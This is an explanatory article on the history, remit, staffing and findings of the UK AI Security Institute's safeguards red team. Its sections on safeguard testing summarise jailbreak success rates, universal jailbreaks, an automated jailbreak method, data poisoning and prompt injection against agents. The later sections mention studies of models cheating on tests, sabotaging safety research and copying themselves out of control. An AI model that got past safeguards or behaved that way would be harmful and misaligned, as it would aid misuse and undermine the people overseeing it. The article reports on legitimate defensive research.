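# The UK AI Security Institute's Safeguard Analysis team: origins, remit and place in the institute

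## How the Frontier AI Taskforce led to a safeguards team

The Safeguard Analysis team is a group of researchers and engineers in the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) who try to break the protections that AI companies put around their models. The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The team works on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Misuse safeguards are technical measures that developers use to try to stop users getting harmful information or actions from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to a mid-2024 AISI job advert, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, the team evaluates attacks that unlock unsafe capabilities, while other teams evaluate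 the capabilities themselves. AISI now files its posts on safeguards under "Red Team", the wider group that has absorbed the team.

No single public document records the team's founding, so its origin has to be reconstructed from press releases, procurement notices, policy papers and job adverts. Contract notices are reliable on dates and money, while job adverts are reliable on what managers wanted to build but much less so on what they already had.

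### From adoption to safety research

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are large AI systems, trained on massive data sets, that people can use for many purposes.) Safety was part of the brief from the start, but the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about national capability and adoption, and it does not mention testing companies' safeguards. Ministers wanted to spend the money on model infrastructure and public service procurement, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

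The emphasis moved towards safety in June, when the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research had become a key focus for the months before the first global AI Safety Summit, due in the UK that autumn. AI companies had also promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes.

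Hogarth had very few people to do that research. The Taskforce sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants and, when Hogarth arrived in June, one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name and counted 50 years of collective frontier AI experience among its researchers, up from Rajkumar's three. Hogarth also argued in the report that government testers were needed because, without a neutral third party, "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". The second report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on 30 October, put the total at 150 years. Neither report gives the number of researchers behind these totals.

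The partnerships in the September report covered what models could do and how they might affect society, and none was about safeguards. ARC Evals, a non-profit, was to assess catastrophic risks from models just beyond the frontier. Trail of Bits, a security firm, was to study the overlap between cybersecurity and frontier AI, and the Collective Intelligence Project was to help develop social evaluations. In October, the Taskforce publicly addressed for the first time whether the protections around models would hold.

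On 2 November, the summit's second day, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the change as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing", with Hogarth staying on as chair and the external advisory board carrying over.

### The Faculty contract and study

The October announcement covered three new contracts, with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI. The government had published it by 18 October, when Carruthers (2023) linked to it from Advai's website in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*. North East Technology Park reposted the government's wording in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). The three firms were to study how far AI could extend people's abilities in specialist areas,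 and "risks around current safeguards". That phrase appears to be the first public sign of safeguards work at the Taskforce. The sentence it comes from describes all three firms together, so it is unclear from the wording which firm had which job.

DSIT reported in its award notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, that it paid Faculty £487,325 under a contract concluded on 5 September 2023. It awarded the contract without competition, on the ground that only Faculty could supply the services "owing to technical reasons". The notice describes the work in one line about a "unique capability" of Faculty's. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public database of contracts, lists the same sum, an end date of 3 November and a link to the AI Safety Summit. The contract began two days before the first progress report, which does not list Faculty among the partners, and ended the day after the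 summit closed.

Neither notice contains the word "safeguard", so linking the £487,325 to the safeguards study is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because the dates fit, the notice points to the summit, and AISI later named Faculty as its partner in pre-summit research on breaking safeguards. The contract may have covered other work too, so the sum is not necessarily the price of that study.

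AISI published the findings on 9 February 2024 in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Faculty and the government's researchers had tried techniques of varying sophistication against the safeguards of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. With basic prompting, users broke the safeguards immediately and got help with a "dual-use" task, one with both legitimate and harmful applications. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and AISI judged that relatively low-skilled people could carry them out. In some cases the safeguards did not trigger when testers looked for harmful information, so no jailbreak was needed. That last result points to a different weakness, because making refusals harder to bypass does not help when the model never refuses.

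This evidence is limited because the account is only one paragraph long and gives no model names, number of attempts or success rates. AISI also cautioned that the purpose of its summit demonstrations, which included misuse, "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field. The study does establish that people without much skill could quickly bypass some safeguards in use in 2023, but not how often this happened or whether some developers' models were harder to misuse than others.

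Another result in the same paper helps to explain why a government would care about weak safeguards. AISI's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to LLMs released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period. Weak safeguards are not much of a problem when a model can answer few such questions, but they matter much more once it can answer most of them, and AISI expected later models to be substantially more capable still.

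### From a finding to a standing function

The institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), went to Parliament in November 2023, three months before the Faculty findings appeared in print. A box in it lists four priorities for early evaluations:

1. Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical science
2. Societal impacts
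3. System safety and security
4. Loss of control

The entry on system safety and security begins: "Current safeguards are unable to prevent determined actors from misusing today's AI systems". Faculty's study, which had only just finished, supports that claim, but the box doesn't name Faculty, and no published document shows that the study was the reason for the entry. DSIT planned work ranging from automated or human-crafted attacks on whole AI systems to close examination of individual safeguard components, along with research into possible remedies. The scope extended beyond jailbreaks to insecure model weights (the trained parameters that someone could steal and run elsewhere) and the adequacy of a developer's cybersecurity. DSIT also conceded that evaluations might not be able to "assure that safeguards are effective", and said that the institute would neither declare any system safe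 nor take responsibility for release decisions.

In January 2024 the institute advertised for a Safeguard Analysis Lead, alongside leads for cyber misuse and for loss of control. The official page, *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, now only directs readers to AISI's own website, but the original text survives in a repost. The successful candidate would "build and lead a team at the intersection of ML [machine learning] and security" and find out how well the safety and security components of frontier systems withstand a range of threats. At that point the institute had a name for the team and a job description for its lead, but the team itself still had to be built.

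The post was still open on 5 February, when the chair's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), listed team lead roles for "our Cyber and Safeguards Analysis work" among the vacancies. AISI then had 23 technical researchers in total and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Hogarth also named safeguards as one of four areas of testing, alongside misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems.

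Four days later the evaluations paper repeated the list and gave some of its background. Before the summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* had, in AISI's summary, set out three key risk areas: misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. The new item on the list was safeguards, though the founding paper had already covered the same ground under another name. The first three are ways in which AI might do harm, whereas a safeguard is a protection against harm. Testing one calls for skills closer to those of a security researcher than those of a biologist or a social scientist. AISI did not explain why it gave the work its own team, but this difference in skills is a plausible reason.

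More than one team also worked on jailbreaking. In another advert from 2024, for a senior scientist to work under the Oxford professor Yarin Gal, AISI described a research workstream called "Capabilities elicitation & jailbreaking". Its purpose was to get closer to the most a model can do, including by developing new jailbreaks, so that AISI's tests would not underestimate models that seem less capable because they refuse to answer. The same attack could therefore be used to test a safeguard in one part of the institute and to get past it and measure the model's capabilities in another.

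The mid-2024 advert describes the Safeguard Analysis Team in the present tense, as a group with sub-teams and a workstream lead, so the team formed between early February and that summer. AISI does not seem to have announced a date.

### The May 2024 results

AISI published its first success rates for attacks on safeguards on 20 May 2024, just before the AI summit in Seoul. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update* (AISI, 2024) gave these rates and also reported on cyber, chemistry and biology, and agent tests. The February account of the Faculty study had given findings but no rates and hardly any method, so this was the first safeguard testing that outsiders could examine in any detail. AISI had already done some testing by then. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth dated the May post's tests to April and mentioned that the institute had previously tested a frontier model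 before its release. The post is bylined "Technical Staff" and does not name the Safeguard Analysis team, so crediting the team with the work is reasonable but unconfirmed.

The exercise covered five publicly available LLMs from major labs, which AISI anonymised as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI reported safeguard results for all of them except Yellow and did not explain the omission. The testers asked each model harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set on capabilities of particular concern. They wrote the private set to cover information that people are unlikely to need for any benign purpose, so a refusal would do little harm to an honest user.

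The testers asked each model the questions directly and also with an attack that AISI had developed in-house for that model. They tuned each attack on a small set of questions and then measured it on separate questions, which guards against an attack that works only on the questions used to tune it. The attacks were relatively basic and used the standard interface open to any paying developer. An automated grader, supplemented by human experts, judged whether the model had complied. AISI reported results for a single attempt and for the most compliant of five answers.

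Without an attack, compliance was fairly low for most models, though the Green model complied with up to 28% of the private questions. With an attack, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. Data Phoenix's newsletter article *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* gives more figures from the post's chart. On the private questions, compliance ranged from 8% to 28% without an attack and from 56% to 100% in a single attempt with one.

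Much of the gap between the single-attempt and five-attempt figures comes from having more attempts. If every attempt succeeded independently at 56%, the lowest single-attempt rate, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.44⁵, or about 98%. The best-of-five figure is a fair measure of exposure because an attacker can retry, but it does not describe how the model behaves on a typical attempt.

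An attack can garble a model's output while making it comply, so compliance alone would not show that the answers were useful. The testers checked for this indirectly by asking the models separate benign questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack, and found no substantial drop in correctness. AISI concluded that an attacked model "may" give correct as well as compliant answers to harmful questions. It could not confirm this directly because neither set of harmful questions came with correct answers to mark against. Still, most of the models did have relevant knowledge, since in the same exercise they had answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.

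The results had several limits. Because AISI anonymised the models, outside readers could not compare developers or check whether a particular model later improved, although AISI sent each developer the detailed findings for its own model. The post does not record how long the attacks took to develop or how likely an ordinary user would be to find them, and AISI listed the latter as something it still had to measure. It had tested single questions and answers, not long tasks. It also had yet to look at other layers of protection, though it planned to. That gap has become more important since, because testing whether a model refuses covers only some of the safeguards developers use. By November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers were combining safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after release to limit the damage when any one of them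 fails.

AISI later measured the expert effort needed to jailbreak models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, for certain categories of malicious request. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

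## What the team tests and what it leaves to others

In the mid-2024 job advert, AISI gave the Safeguard Analysis team the job of safeguard evaluation, which measures how hard it is to get past the protections around a model's abilities. It left capability evaluation, which measures the abilities themselves, to its other research teams. The team's scope included conventional security attacks as well as attacks on the machine learning itself. The advert also names two sub-teams. Evaluations & Red Teaming was to build and run the tests, while Emerging Threats was to work out how new functions in frontier systems would change AISI's view of their security against misuse.

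AISI's science team studies, for example, how much an unprotected model could help someone asking about a dangerous virus. The safeguards team tests the model with its protections in place, as a customer would meet it, to find out how much time and skill it takes to get that help anyway. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes a measurement broadly of the first kind. Non-experts who used frontier models to write lab protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

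Judging risk requires testing both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people try to make something dangerous, and a capable model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 5%. Without safeguards, the model adds 40 successes. If safeguards make nine in ten people give up on the model before it helps them, it adds four. A much weaker model with no safeguards, which raises the chance from 1% to only 1.1%, adds one. A jailbreak test alone would make the weaker model look more dangerous, even though it adds fewer successes than the protected one. A capability test alone would also mislead, because the capable model would score the same with or without its safeguards.

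### Three problems and four kinds of safeguard

AISI set the team three research problems in 2025 and described them in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*.

The first is misuse of hosted models, which run on computers that a well-meaning company controls. The attacker is usually a user, but AISI also counts insiders, as well as customers who misuse a fine-tuning API, an interface for training a hosted model further on their own data.

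The second problem is attacks by third parties, who may plant harmful material in the model's training data ("data poisoning") or in something the model reads while it works ("prompt injection"), or tamper with the weights directly ("model poisoning"). AISI worries most about attacks on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, because an attacker who takes control of one could make it leak sensitive information. This problem extends the team's remit beyond ordinary misuse, since the safeguard has to protect the user from someone else.

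The third problem is the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. AISI sorts the safeguards for hosted models into four kinds, and most of them stop working once the weights are public:

| Kind of safeguard | Example on a hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Stays in the model, but users can train it away |
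| System | Monitoring conversations in real time | Users can run the model without the monitor |
| Access | Reserving less restricted or more advanced systems for vetted users | Anyone can download the weights |
| Maintenance | Fixing newly found weaknesses quickly | The developer cannot patch copies that others hold |

System, access and maintenance safeguards all depend on the developer continuing to run the model. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but an attacker who has them can study the model's inner workings and retrain it cheaply. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. AISI saw early evidence that filtering harmful material out of the training data can do this while leaving benign abilities intact, though it was unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.

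### Hard cases at the boundary

Criminal misuse doesn't fit the distinction well. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, a separate team works on it. With government partners, AISI wrote queries asking for technical help with crimes, varied the wording to build a large dataset, and ran it on a range of models. An LLM then graded each response as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers would suggest weak refusal training, so this tests a safeguard and, by the advert's definition, ought to belong to the Safeguard Analysis team.

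The safeguards team tests how models respond to attacks, but it also measures whether they comply with plain harmful requests, as the criminal misuse team does. The criminal misuse tests consist of single text requests, with no attempt to overcome a refusal. The safeguards team's AgentHarm benchmark, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, tests whether LLM agents will carry out harmful tasks, and leading models proved "surprisingly compliant" without any jailbreak. AISI now uses the benchmark, including tasks it keeps private, when it tests safeguards before a model's release. The teams therefore seem to divide the work partly by subject. The criminal misuse team planned to consult the safeguards team on user monitoring, which aims to identify people with malicious intent.

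The team's remit more clearly excludes misalignment, a model's own tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that misuse safeguards "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". Refusal training, for instance, relies on the model to refuse, so it offers little protection if the model is the source of the threat. AISI gave this problem to two other groups. Its Control researchers test whether monitoring and restrictions would work against a model trying to get round them, and its Alignment researchers look for ways to build models that would not try to. The Control researchers also use red teams, and Safeguard Analysis, Control and Alignment later became sub-teams of one group.

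### What developers get from the team

The team publishes general guidance and also tests particular companies' systems. In February 2025 it proposed a five-step process for developers, which it summarised in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions the developer is making.
2. List the safeguards planned for the finished system.
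3. Document the evidence that they work, such as red-teaming results, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write out the justification.

A company's usage policy might forbid customers to use a model for cyberattacks. In the first step, the team would have the company restate this rule about customers as a requirement that its safeguards prevent such use. A tester can then try to prove that they don't. The process doesn't cover security against theft of the model, although AISI's founding paper listed insecure weights among its concerns.

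The fifth step leaves the developer to judge how much evidence is enough. AISI took up that question in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, written with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. The paper works through an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. A hypothetical developer first has red-teamers attack its safeguards, often one component at a time, and combines the results to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. It then puts that estimate into an "uplift model", together with capability evaluations and an analysis of likely attackers, to estimate how far the safeguards would reduce real misuse (the sum above with 1,000 people is a very crude version of this). After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate, for instance by paying people to report jailbreaks. If the risk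 becomes unacceptable, it strengthens the safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

The safety case is probably weakest on how real attackers behave. Professional red-teamers can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but not how soon a criminal would give up. AISI planned studies of how people's background, training and collaboration affect their ability to jailbreak models, which would fill part of this gap. AISI presents the safety case as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards.

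Companies take part in the direct testing voluntarily. The team tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time. It has also tested OpenAI's models. According to the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the red team tells the companies about the problems it finds, and they try to fix them and report back.

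### How long the safeguards hold

By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. In tests with requests for help with biological misuse, experts needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak one system as another. The first took them 10 minutes, because they could use a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

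This comparison covers two anonymous systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it does not establish a general trend. AISI found much less progress outside biology and among open-weight models, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The timings also measure how readily a model complied, not whether a novice could use its answers. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributed the differences mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences.

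In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, where AISI had usually found jailbreaks much harder, so the shorter time does not show a decline. It may well reflect stronger protection than the same hacking request would have met a year earlier, but the newspaper does not define success precisely enough to confirm this.

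AISI argues that even if experts can break every safeguard, making them take a few more hours to break is worthwhile because safeguards delay misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so sooner or later someone will offer that ability without protection. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay cheap, broad access for malicious users, giving governments and companies time to prepare. The argument is plausible, but the value of safeguards then depends on how fast unprotected models catch up and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

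### A tester without powers

AISI can tell a company that its safeguards have failed, but it cannot make the company act. It has never claimed to certify models as safe or to decide on releases. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI "is not a regulator". The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models.

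AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. It says its published agenda has gaps because the work is sensitive, and it leaves out all details of its dual-use science research. AISI has good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but secrecy makes it hard for Parliament or the public to check whether a company has fixed the problems the team found.

AISI's access to models depends on goodwill. Computer Weekly reported that, before the 2024 general election, an earlier Commons committee was concerned that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models. The problem became more serious in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to share their latest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior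 US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

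The episode intensified the argument over whether voluntary testing was enough. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had made a different point in a September interview with Fortune, saying that testing AI was not enough and that countries also had to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Later in October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

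The government gave its fullest reply of the month on 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting children had achieved little without a state able to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for AISI, which has plenty of expertise but no law to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*, reported that the message to developers was "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which leaves the decision with them.

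The legislative plan was narrower than the promise. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to address AI-powered threats and loss of control, including through reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Narayan also confirmed that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

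In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more, listing ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. These included the lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims independently and restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed, which is the difficulty open weights pose for the team. Cavanaugh and Camilleri agreed that AISI could no longer assume it would get early access, but they proposed that it also take on work other than pre-release testing, such as helping British firms become trusted evaluators.

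Legal powers would help if a company refused to cooperate or ignored the team's findings. They might not have prevented September's interruption, which began with a request from the US government to American companies. The committee noted that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than Narayan on 30 November, though he mainly argued for an international agreement. AISI had just warned him in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. In a committee exchange published in Byrne's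 *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he suggested that these experts might work inside the companies' labs.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. It also cited another £500 million that the Budget had already set aside for a package including frontier AI testing and cyber defence. The government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to meet tougher security rules and report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement would not oblige AI developers to show AISI a model before release or to fix weaknesses the team found.

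## Who leads and staffs the team, and how it joined the Red Team

Xander Davies has led the Safeguard Analysis team since at least February 2025, and probably since 2024. He now shares that job with Eric Winsor and also heads the wider Red Team. AISI does not seem to publish an organisation chart or a staff list for the team, so most of what follows comes from job adverts and staff profiles. An advert is good evidence of who was in charge when AISI wrote it, but job sites can show old text under a new date.

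### Leaders and advisers

AISI advertised for someone to build and lead the team in January 2024. By early July, it was telling applicants that they would work closely with a "Safeguard Analysis Workstream Lead". AISI did not name the lead, and there seems to be no public record of who held the post that month.

Xander Davies was probably the team's first leader. According to *Xander Davies*, a profile from OATML, the Oxford research group where he is a PhD student, he was on AISI's founding team and "founded and led" Safeguards Analysis. In a February talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025) introduced himself as the team's leader and described what "my team" had done in 2024. An undated profile from the research organisation FAR.AI, also titled *Xander Davies*, gives him the title "Workstream Lead" but places him at the American institute, evidently by mistake. None of these pages gives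 a start date, so someone else could have led the team before him.

The later adverts are clearer because they name the team's leader. The first, AISI's *Research Scientist* (2025), is dated 12 October. The other three are from 2026: *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, online by 18 February; a version of the same advert with an April deadline; and *Misuse Red Team*, with a September deadline.

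| Advert | Name of the team | Leader | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Safeguard Analysis Team | Workstream lead, not named | None named |
| October 2025 | Safeguard Analysis Team | Xander Davies | Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal |
| February and April 2026 | Misuse Red Team | Eric Winsor and Xander Davies | Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal |
| September 2026 | Misuse Red Team | Eric Winsor and Xander Davies | None named |

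Winsor's name first appears beside Davies's after the team joined the Red Team, and by then Davies had a larger role. In December 2025, *Xander Davies*, a profile by MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, gave his title as "Safeguards Team Lead" but also described him as the leader of AISI's "Red Teaming group". The New York Times also called him the red team's leader in May 2026. It seems that Winsor runs much of the misuse work while Davies oversees the whole group, but AISI has not explained how they divide the work.

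The AI Safety Institute listed Irving and Gal among its three research directors in February 2024. Gal also co-supervises Davies's PhD. As well as advising the team, both co-wrote, with Davies and Winsor, the paper on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for breaking well-defended models. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page described Irving as a former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. Their departures probably explain why the September advert names no advisers.

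### Other named staff

MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* lists six mentors for a research stream covering misuse, alignment and control: Davies, Winsor, Robert Kirk, Alexandra Souly, Giorgi Giglemiani and Asa Cooper Stickland.

Kirk, a research scientist, worked on misuse until recently, mainly on evaluating safeguards and reducing the risks of open-weight models. He co-wrote the example safety case of May 2025. He changed subject as the group widened, and MATS now describes him as acting lead of the sub-team that tests models for misalignment.

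According to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, Souly has also helped to test both misuse safeguards and alignment before companies release their models. She worked on two public benchmarks, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. She is the first author, and Kirk the last, of an October 2025 study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes.

Giglemiani is another co-author of the Boundary Point Jailbreaking paper. Cooper Stickland works on control red teaming and on "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study misalignment. Winsor's publications are mostly about misuse. They include AgentHarm and a paper on the limits of defending fine-tuning APIs, both written with Davies and Souly.

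### From a separate team to part of the Red Team

In its 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute divided its research into "Risks" and "Solutions". The risks teams studied the harm AI might do in areas such as cyber misuse, criminal misuse and human influence. Safeguard Analysis was one of the solutions teams, along with Control and Alignment. The division was never strict, and the safeguards team worked with the cyber and dual-use science teams on how attackers might behave.

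The Red Team now has three sub-teams, which AISI describes in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a general advert from 2026:

- **Misuse** carries on the old Safeguard Analysis work, including the search for new kinds of attack and the building of automated attack tools.
- **Alignment** looks for misalignment in frontier models, including deception, sabotage of research and attempts by a model to copy itself out of its developer's control.
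- **Control** works with AI companies to test their defences against misaligned models.

In 2024, two sub-teams, Emerging Threats and Evaluations & Red Teaming, worked on the same subject but did different types of work. The group now divides its work by the source of the danger and the kind of protection. "Red teaming", previously half of one sub-team's name, is now the name of the whole group.

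The change probably happened between mid-October and late November 2025. AISI still used the name Safeguard Analysis Team in its advert of 12 October. *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (AI Security Institute, 2025), a blog post from the week before a machine learning conference in early December, credited the testing of misuse safeguards to "AISI's Red Team". Both dates are uncertain, because AISI may have written the October advert earlier, and Davies's two titles in December suggest that the old and new names overlapped for a while. The Misuse sub-team first appears by name in the February 2026 advert. That advert's text was probably new, because it mentions Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and AISI published its post on that method on 17 February.

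AISI does not seem to have announced or explained the reorganisation, but Davies had described a likely reason in his February 2025 talk. He said he spent a lot of time with the institute's control and alignment researchers and found that most of his work related in some way to theirs. One of his team's four goals for the year was to transfer its techniques to their problems. The overlap is clearest with monitors. A company might use one AI system to watch for customers who want help with a weapon, and another to watch for attempted sabotage by its own model. In both cases, testers have to find harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, and many of the same tools will help.

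The merger left some of AISI's related work in other teams. On 12 October 2026 AISI's job board still listed a separate Alignment team alongside the Red Team under "Solutions", and the Cyber & Autonomous Systems and chemical and biological teams under "Risks". In December 2025 AISI also advertised a post in its Societal Resilience team, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, to work on safeguards for open-source models.

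The Red Team also fits less obviously under "Solutions" than Safeguard Analysis did. In the 2025 agenda, AISI expected its Autonomous Systems team, which was on the risks side, to measure how inclined models were to preserve themselves or evade control. The Red Team's Alignment sub-team now does very similar work. AISI has not said whether staff or projects moved from one team to the other.

### How far the focus widened

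The AI Security Institute (AISI) labels its blog posts by team. On 12 November 2026 its Red Team page listed 13 posts, going back to February 2025. The oldest are labelled "Red Team" even though that team probably did not exist when AISI published them. The page's address still contains the word "safeguards".

The subject of these posts changes abruptly in late 2025. Of the six published up to 9 October, five concern misuse safeguards and one concerns data poisoning by outsiders. Of the seven published from 26 November onwards, only the post on Boundary Point Jailbreaking is about misuse. Five concern what models do of their own accord, such as cheating in tests or sabotaging safety research, and one is about the monitors that AI companies use to oversee their models.

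This is good evidence that the Red Team covers more than Safeguard Analysis did, but much weaker evidence that the staff who worked on misuse now work on something else. Other AISI teams were already studying autonomous behaviour in early 2025, so part of the shift comes from which researchers now publish under the Red Team label. There are also only 13 posts, and counting them gives a short update the same weight as a project that took months.

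It also excludes work that AISI keeps private. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four testers use an automated attack to make a chatbot give instructions for making a biological weapon. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The same article covered the six-hour attack on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Neither exercise has its own post on the Red Team page, where the only misuse post of 2026 dates from February.

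The adverts say more about the misuse work itself, and they point to continuity. AISI gave applicants the same four sample projects in October 2025 and September 2026:

1. Building automated attacks on safeguards
2. Creating a benchmark for monitoring that looks for misuse across many interactions with a model
3. Studying data poisoning and defences against it
4. Testing the safeguards of frontier systems and reporting the results to developers

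The 2025 advert was about protecting systems from "bad actors", and the 2026 versions added "misaligned AI systems". AISI also began to count experience in alignment or control as an advantage. The Misuse sub-team seems to have kept its old job within a new group that has a wider remit.

### Size, recruitment and pay

The whole Red Team had about a dozen people in September 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team* advert. AISI gives no figure for the Misuse sub-team. It would have about four people if the three sub-teams were equal in size, but there is no evidence that they are.

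There is no current official figure for AISI's total headcount. Its *About* page, as of 22 November 2026, lists "100+ technical staff", which excludes people in policy, operations and strategy. On that basis, the Red Team makes up no more than about 12% of the technical staff. In May, the New York Times put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees. Either AISI grew over the summer or the newspaper's figure left some people out.

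AISI recruits research scientists and research engineers for the misuse work. The scientists usually choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. The engineers usually build the systems that run those experiments at scale, and are responsible for the systems' speed and reliability. AISI lets people combine the two roles or alternate between them. MATS's entry for Winsor gives his title as research engineer but also describes him as a research scientist.

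AISI has come to look for a more specialised background. In an advert posted on 25 July 2025, it was keen to hire security researchers from outside AI, including specialists in hardware and web technology. The advert still used the name AI Safety Institute, five months after the renaming, so it may have been written before it was posted. By October AISI mainly wanted people with research experience on large language models and peer-reviewed publications, and experience of attacking other kinds of system had become optional.

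Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority. The top of the range was £135,000 in mid-2024 and has been £145,000 since at least July 2025. This pay consists of an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance" that tops it up. At the highest level, AISI raised the base salary from £68,770 in the February 2026 advert to £74,605 in the September one, and cut the allowance by the same amount. Recruits still gain slightly, because AISI's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary and so rose from about £19,900 to £21,600 a year.

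This is high pay for the civil service but far below what some of these people could earn elsewhere. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that Davies had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The Red Team is so small that losing two people to such offers would cut its staff by about a sixth.

Every recruit must pass a criminal record check and the government's baseline personnel screening. AISI also strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and some roles need higher clearance. It can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but a counter-terrorist check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Requiring eligibility would exclude most researchers arriving from abroad, which may be why AISI makes it only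 a preference.

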